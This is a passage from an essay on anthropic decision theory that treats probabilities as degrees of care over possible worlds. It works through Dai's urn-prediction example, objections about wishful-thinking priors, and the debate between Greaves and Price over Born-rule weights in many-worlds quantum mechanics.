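- −1, 1, −2, 2, −3, 3, …

If the ultrafilter treats the set of even positions as large, both series sum to 0. If we put a 0 in front of each series and keep the same ultrafilter, the first sums to ω/2 and the second to −ω/2. Starting the count one place earlier therefore creates an infinite difference between them.

Unlike people who live on a street, possible worlds have no natural order, so the share of them that are rainy depends on how we list them. If rainy and dry worlds alternate, half are rainy, but if we list the same worlds with two rainy ones before each dry one, two-thirds are. *PSA* recognises this problem and suggests that the only principled order might come from a universal machine, which could bring back something like the universal distribution.

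A reader of *PSA* pointed out that counting programs does that. If we count all strings of L bits equally, a complete 10-bit program begins 2^(L − 10) of them and a 13-bit program begins 2^(L − 13), so the ratio is 8 to 1 however large L becomes. This is Dai's argument about sharing care equally among strings. It needs no hyperreal numbers, and it also depends on the machine in the same way. The reader presented it as a derivation of the simplicity weights. It is a good derivation, but it means that someone who counts programs has chosen weights.

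Another commenter objected that counting fails even for a biased coin, whose two results aren't equally likely. The author replied that a quantum universe is a single mathematical structure, within which we should use the probabilities of quantum theory. The commenter thought this might be unsatisfying, because the universal distribution deals with universes and what happens inside them in a single step. The author answered that, strictly speaking, the proposal also adds up all the computations that lead to one's observations, like UDASSA, rather than adding up universes. Whether the result agrees with quantum theory then depends on whether it brings back some form of the simplicity weights. The author also conceded that adding everything up doesn't explain why we aren't Boltzmann brains.

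Ord's method works best when two options differ in only a few places, as when someone plants one more apple tree. The options of an algorithm that runs in infinitely many worlds differ in infinitely many places. The umbrella program gains 5 by taking the umbrella in each rainy world and loses 5 by taking it in each dry one. If we list rainy and dry worlds alternately, the running totals are 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, and the result is either 5 or 0, depending on the ultrafilter. If we list two rainy worlds for each dry one, taking the umbrella is infinitely better than leaving it, and if we list two dry worlds for each rainy one, it is infinitely worse. The designer still has to choose how much rainy worlds count relative to dry ones, but now does so by choosing the order of the list.

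## Checking that evidence still matters

The umbrella program never sets a world's weight to zero, whatever forecast it reads. An agent like this can still learn from experience. A simple guessing game shows how, and also shows how much the learning depends on the agent's starting weights.

### Predicting the next ball

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai considers an urn with five red balls and five white ones. A program draws them one at a time without putting any back. Before each draw, it runs the agent's algorithm S on the list of colours so far, and S returns q, its probability that the next ball is red. S scores log₂ q if the ball is red and log₂(1 − q) if it is white. A perfect prediction scores zero, and a confident wrong one scores far below zero.

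The agent cares equally about all 3,628,800 orders in which the balls could come out, and it wants the highest average score. Half the orders begin with a red ball, so its best first prediction is 1/2.

Now suppose the first ball is red. The answer that S gives to the input "red" affects the score only in the 1,814,400 orders that begin with red. The second ball is red in 806,400 of these and white in 1,008,000, so the answer contributes

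806,400 · log₂ q + 1,008,000 · log₂(1 − q)

to the total score. An expression of the form a · log q + b · log(1 − q) is largest when q = a/(a + b), which here is 4/9. The orders that begin with white keep their full weight in the sum. But the program never runs S on "red" in any of them, so they contribute the same amount whatever q is.

An agent that updated would also predict 4/9, because four of the nine remaining balls are red. In Dai's sample run, the draws are red, red, white, white, red, red, red and then three whites. The predictions are 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and then zero three times. The total score is −7.98, as it would be for any other order. An agent that ignored the colours and always predicted 1/2 would score −10.

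As with the umbrella program's sponsor, the best predictions would no longer match updating if anything in the other orders depended on them. Suppose that in every order beginning with white, the program also ran S on "red" and added log₂ of the answer to the score. The best answer to "red" would then be 13/18, or about 0.72, but this would not be the agent's opinion about the next ball.

What the agent learns also depends on its weights. If it cared equally about all 1,024 possible sequences of ten colours, it would predict 1/2 after every history and never learn anything. If it divided its care equally among urns with anywhere from zero to ten red balls, seeing one red ball would raise its prediction to 2/3. So the same observation can lower the prediction, raise it or leave it unchanged. If the weights are a matter of care, we should ask what stops an agent from having whichever weights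 it would enjoy.

### Caring only about the worlds where one wins

A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* argued that if there is no fact about which world is real, then creationists and atheists differ only in taste. The commenter added that it would be more pleasant to adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, which favours worlds where everything works out.

The reply in defence of Dai's view was that the weights describe what people already care about. People don't change the weights, for the same reason they don't change their utility function to give everything infinite utility.

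This works against an agent that is thinking of changing its weights. Suppose a $1 lottery ticket has one chance in ten million of winning $1 million. By ordinary weights, the ticket loses 90 cents on average. An agent that rewrote itself to give half its care to the worlds where its ticket wins would value the ticket at about $500,000 and spend all its money on tickets. But the agent has to use its current weights to decide whether to rewrite itself, and by those weights, the rewritten agent would lose an average of 90 cents on every ticket.

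Someone later asked Garrabrant why he hadn't walked into a casino and cared really hard about winning. Another participant answered that this confuses badly wanting to win with the attitude the agent would need, which is to care about everything else in its life only on the condition that it wins. Gamblers who badly want to win still care what happens to them if they lose.

Dai's critic also asked why anyone should spend effort on worlds that are hard to improve when there are infinitely many worlds where things go well for the critic by default. The critic questioned why simple worlds should get special attention, since there are also worlds where people get what they want in proportion to how much of their skin they have covered in red paint.

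The worlds that go well by default aren't a problem, because the agent's choices make no difference there. Its decisions depend on the worlds it can affect, even if it cares less about them. The body-paint worlds are harder to dismiss. An agent that cared mainly about them would paint itself red, and that would be the right choice given how it weights the worlds.

The defender asked what the critic would do if someone proved that all possible worlds are real. Would the critic put everything into lottery tickets, or carry on much as before? Someone who would carry on already seems to care more about simple worlds. The critic thought this was a good point, but still felt there was a question about what they would experience. They had tried wishing for things when they were younger, and the failure seemed to be evidence about the kind of world they lived in.

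People might carry on as before for other reasons, such as habit or a lingering belief that only one world is real. But appealing to memory doesn't settle the matter either, because an agent whose weights favour worlds where luck evens out would take many failed wishes as a sign that the next one will come true. Treating the weights as beliefs doesn't remove this circularity, since a believer also needs starting weights before learning anything from past failures.

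The defender also suggested that wishful thinkers have ordinary weights but miscalculate what follows from them, because the brain rewards us for expecting good things even when we reason badly. This seems right about most people who buy lottery tickets, but it doesn't settle the case of an agent that really does care mostly about winning.

Even that agent responds to evidence. What it does after seeing a losing ticket matters only in worlds where it lost. If it gives those worlds any weight, it will compare them and plan sensibly, at least until someone offers it another ticket. If it gives them no weight, it has no reason to do anything. A designer should therefore ensure that, for each input the agent could receive, the agent gives weight to at least one world where it receives that input.

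### Teapots and colliders

We can call the wishful agent unusual, but it is hard to say what it has got wrong. In the comments on Benya's post, Kokotajlo gave an example of his worry about protecting theories by adjusting our values. Suppose the universe is so large that every physically possible thing happens somewhere, and someone believes a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter. Infinitely many copies of this person live in solar systems with such a teapot. The person could defend the belief by giving those copies more weight, while insisting that no individual matters more than any other. Kokotajlo asked whether this differed in principle from giving more weight to simple worlds.

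Garrabrant said that it didn't, at least objectively, and compared the question to why killing is bad, for which he also had no principled reason. But from his point of view killing really is bad, and not because he thinks so. In the same way, simple worlds would still matter more even if he changed his mind about them.

Kokotajlo concluded that the theory gets no credit for fitting normal behaviour. He also imagined a society divided over which simplicity weighting to use, with each side expecting a different result from a huge particle collider. He thought their disagreement would be ethical and that running the collider could not influence it. The losing side would say that it had never made a prediction, and would conclude that it lived in a more complicated world than it had planned for.

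Garrabrant didn't answer the collider case, but the urn example suggests part of an answer. Suppose theory A gives each run of the collider a 90% chance of producing a flash, and theory B gives it a 10% chance. The A party gives A 99 times as much weight as B, and the B party does the reverse. Each flash multiplies A's importance relative to B in later choices by nine. After four flashes, the B party, which began by favouring B 99 to 1, favours A by about 66 to 1. Both parties will now spend their money as if A were true, so the experiment has ended their practical disagreement.

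Evidence can also count against the teapot, as the flashes did against theory B. If astronomers find nothing in a search that would rarely miss a teapot, the believer's next decision matters only in worlds where the search found nothing. This greatly reduces the weight of the teapot worlds relative to the others.

Kokotajlo is right about the bets the B party made before the first flash. We would ordinarily say the party had guessed badly. With caring weights, it can say it was betting for the sake of the worlds where B is true, and that many of the bets paid off there. It has lost money here but has nothing to retract. Someone who cares mostly about worlds where the laws of physics will change tomorrow could lose the same bet every day and never admit a mistake. A person with equally stubborn beliefs would lose just as much, but we could say they were wrong.

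Kokotajlo accepted that the theory might be more plausible than the teapot for other reasons. The argument has to depend on those reasons, because Garrabrant conceded in his reply that fitting normal behaviour is not enough.

### An announcement that everything exists

Benya agrees that the most reasonable hypothesis is that all mathematical structures exist equally, but notices that it has strange consequences for what we can learn from observation. Suppose somebody interfered with Earth's history so that orchids never evolved, but otherwise left the laws of physics alone. Physicists there would discover the same simple laws as ours and assume that those laws had produced their world. They would be wrong, because without the interference the laws produce a world with orchids. For all we know, our world is the one that needed interference. If all these worlds exist equally, most people who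 conclude that they live in a simple world are mistaken.

One reader answered that we can find out by looking, and that our world looks simple. Kokotajlo replied that a complicated world could look the same. Benya thinks we should all act as if our world is simple anyway, because this is best for people whose world really is simple, and he cares most about them. On this view, evidence can guide what an agent does without making it likely that the agent's own world is simple.

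Benya defends his plan to wait for something like the voice's announcement on the grounds that, if there is a real difference between existing and not existing, ignoring it could be a disaster. If there is no difference, he still acts correctly in every world where the announcement occurs, and he thinks this achieves most of what he could have achieved in the simple worlds.

To check the last step, suppose the orderly worlds have a total weight of 1, the worlds with an announcement have a total weight of c, and acting correctly is equally valuable in both. If all structures exist equally, the plan achieves c times as much in the announcement worlds as it could have achieved in the orderly ones. This is practically nothing if c is 2^−500, but 90% as much if c is 0.9.

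But a weight of 0.9 would disrupt ordinary life. Benya also wants to ignore the possibility that purple pumpkins are about to fall from the sky. Suppose wearing a hard hat reduces his comfort by 1 unit but saves him 100 units if pumpkins fall. He should wear it if the pumpkin worlds have more than about 1% of the weight of the orderly ones. They do if one disorderly event barely reduces a world's weight. If such worlds had only a millionth of the weight, he could go without the hat, but the plan would also achieve only a millionth as much. It could still be a good plan, but only because so much is at stake if existence does make a difference.

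A reader asked what Benya would conclude if the voice instead announced that all structures do *not* exist. Benya agreed that he would draw the same conclusion, since this would be just as disorderly. The reader then pointed out that the message hardly matters, and that the event would be equally good evidence for God, a simulation, a hallucination or a prank. The reader would bet on one of the last two. An agent that weights worlds by simplicity should probably agree, because describing a world with an elaborate prank takes far fewer extra bits than describing one with a voice written into its laws.

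Benya also considers the possibility that some mathematical structures don't exist, but space is infinite and quantum measurements split the world into branches. Physics might then supply some of the weights.

### Caring about quantum branches

According to the *many-worlds* interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the world. Each branch has a weight, equal to the squared size of a number called its amplitude. Under the *Born rule*, this weight is the probability of the result. But if every result is certain to occur, it is unclear what there is to assign probabilities to.

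In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) proposes that a rational agent cares about its future selves in proportion to the weights of their branches. Suppose you can sign a form before a measurement. If you sign, your successor in one branch gets chocolate and your successor in the other has to eat olives, which you hate. If you don't sign, neither gets anything. You know exactly what will happen, but you still have to decide how to balance the two successors' interests. If the chocolate is as good as the olives are bad, you should sign when the chocolate branch has more than half the weight.

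Greaves argues against caring equally about every branch, though that might seem fairer, because there is no definite number of branches. They form through a gradual physical process, and we can divide the same quantum state into branches more or less finely. Small changes in how we divide it can greatly change the number of branches with a given result, but not their total weight.

The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace tried to prove that rational agents must follow the Born rule. Their proof assumes that an agent doesn't care how the experimenters carry out a measurement, as long as it has the same possible results and payoffs. Greaves finds this assumption hard to justify for an agent that feels no uncertainty, and is prepared to accept the rule as a basic principle of rationality instead.

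Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, doubts that rationality requires this. Price imagines that a shark has bitten off his leg and a clinic offers to replace it. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up without it. This makes the offer much less attractive, and learning that the copy will be in a branch with very low weight doesn't make it more attractive. Suppose the new leg is worth 10, the copy's loss is 100 and the copy's branch has a weight of 0.01. The weighted sum is 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, so an agent that follows Greaves's rule accepts.

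Price argues that we ordinarily give little thought to the victims of unlikely accidents because we are confident they won't exist. In the many-worlds case they certainly will, so we need some other reason to discount their pain. Greaves had suggested that low-weight successors are just as real but that there is less of them. Price can't see why that should matter to someone concerned for their welfare.

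If all the branches exist, an agent can also care about how good and bad fortune are distributed among them. Price compares this to leaving money to seven children. Many people would rather give $1,000 to each than $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the last, even though the unequal gifts would leave no child worse off. Someone who feels the same way about branches might refuse the leg. But the same person might buy lottery tickets, because most of their successors would lose a trivial amount and one would certainly win the jackpot. This differs from wishful thinking because the person knows about the losing branches and cares about them too.

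Price concludes that the rule of weighting branches is a mere preference. This is a problem for Greaves, who wants a principle of rationality, but not for Garrabrant, who claims only that his simplicity weights are a preference.

### Learning which weights are right

A defender of many worlds also has to explain how experiments can support the theory. Suppose a theory gives the result "up" a weight of 0.8 in each of 100 measurements. Every possible sequence of results occurs in some branch. About 96% of these sequences contain between 40 and 60 ups, but sequences with between 70 and 90 ups have about 99% of the total weight.

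An agent can use the weights to learn in the same way as with the urn. Suppose a physicist thinks this theory is as likely as a rival that gives "up" a weight of 0.5, and plans a response to every sequence. The 0.8 theory gives any particular sequence with 80 ups about 235 million times as much weight as the rival does, so the physicist should plan to act on the 0.8 theory after seeing such a sequence. If that theory is true, some successors will see 50 ups and act on the rival, but their branches have very little weight.

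Greaves defends ordinary updating with an argument about bets. How much an agent cares about each branch determines the odds at which it will bet on a result. If it updates by some other rule, a bookmaker can offer it a series of bets that loses money in every branch. Greaves admits that this argument doesn't work against an agent that treats the result as irrelevant and keeps its old opinions.

Price defends that agent in *Probability in the Everett World*. If you already accept many worlds and see heads, you can reason that tails has occurred in another branch, as you always knew it would. Your total evidence is the same whichever result you see, so you learn nothing about the weights. Price also thinks Greaves's argument is circular, because it starts from the agent's betting odds, and someone who doubts that any odds are correct in a branching world may not have betting odds.

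Price also imagines a heretic who accepts the theory but bets as though two branches had weights of 1/3 and 2/3, when the theory gives each 1/2. If history had only one course, we could hope to correct the heretic by pointing to how often each result occurs. In a branching world, every frequency occurs in some branch, and we can dismiss the branches that suit the heretic only by appealing to the weights in dispute. Kokotajlo's collider raises the same difficulty.

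In *Everett and evidence*, Greaves and Myrvold (2008) give an account of evidence that doesn't assume many worlds is true. They conclude that statistical results can confirm a branching theory just as they can confirm a theory of chance. In *Solution(?) to the Everettian Evidential Problem*, Greaves (2007) explains that the method builds on the decision theory of Savage and de Finetti. That theory doesn't depend on any particular physics, so someone who doesn't know whether the world branches can use it.

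Dawid and Thébault (2014) argue that Deutsch and Wallace give us no basis for rejecting many worlds if experiments contradict the Born rule, whereas Greaves and Myrvold derive the rule from experimental data. Price could still object that an agent concerned with fairness between branches need not have the preferences that Savage's axioms require. But an agent that does have them can learn from experiments which weights to use.

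### When physics supplies no weights

In a later paper, Greaves proposes imagining the theory without the weights to identify what they contribute. An agent with preferences about all mathematical structures starts in roughly that position. It has been told only that everything possible happens somewhere. That claim gives it no guidance about what to do, and no observation could test the claim.

Once the agent has some weights, it can learn as it does from the urn. But physicists can also investigate quantum weights through other observable effects of amplitudes, such as interference, and the agent's weights on universes have no such effects. If two physicists disagree about whether a weight is 0.8 or 0.5, they disagree about an atom, and on Greaves and Myrvold's account, a hundred measurements should bring them close to agreement. Two agents may agree about every mathematical and physical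 fact and still disagree about how much a universe with a 10-bit program should count relative to one with a 13-bit program. No theory specifies the correct weights for universes, so a heretic has none to defy.

Price's question about the legless copy still applies. If both universes exist, an injury in the one with the longer program is as real as an injury in the other. Garrabrant can answer that he cares less about the first injury, but someone who shares Price's feelings about the copy will find that hard to accept.

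A designer could take the weights of branches within each universe from physics and choose only the relative weights of the universes. Suppose the designer gives one universe eight times the weight of another. Experiments that favour the lighter universe by a factor of a million would then make it count 125,000 times as much as the heavier one in the agent's later decisions. The agent would adjust quickly, but no experiment could show that the original ratio should have been eight rather than two.
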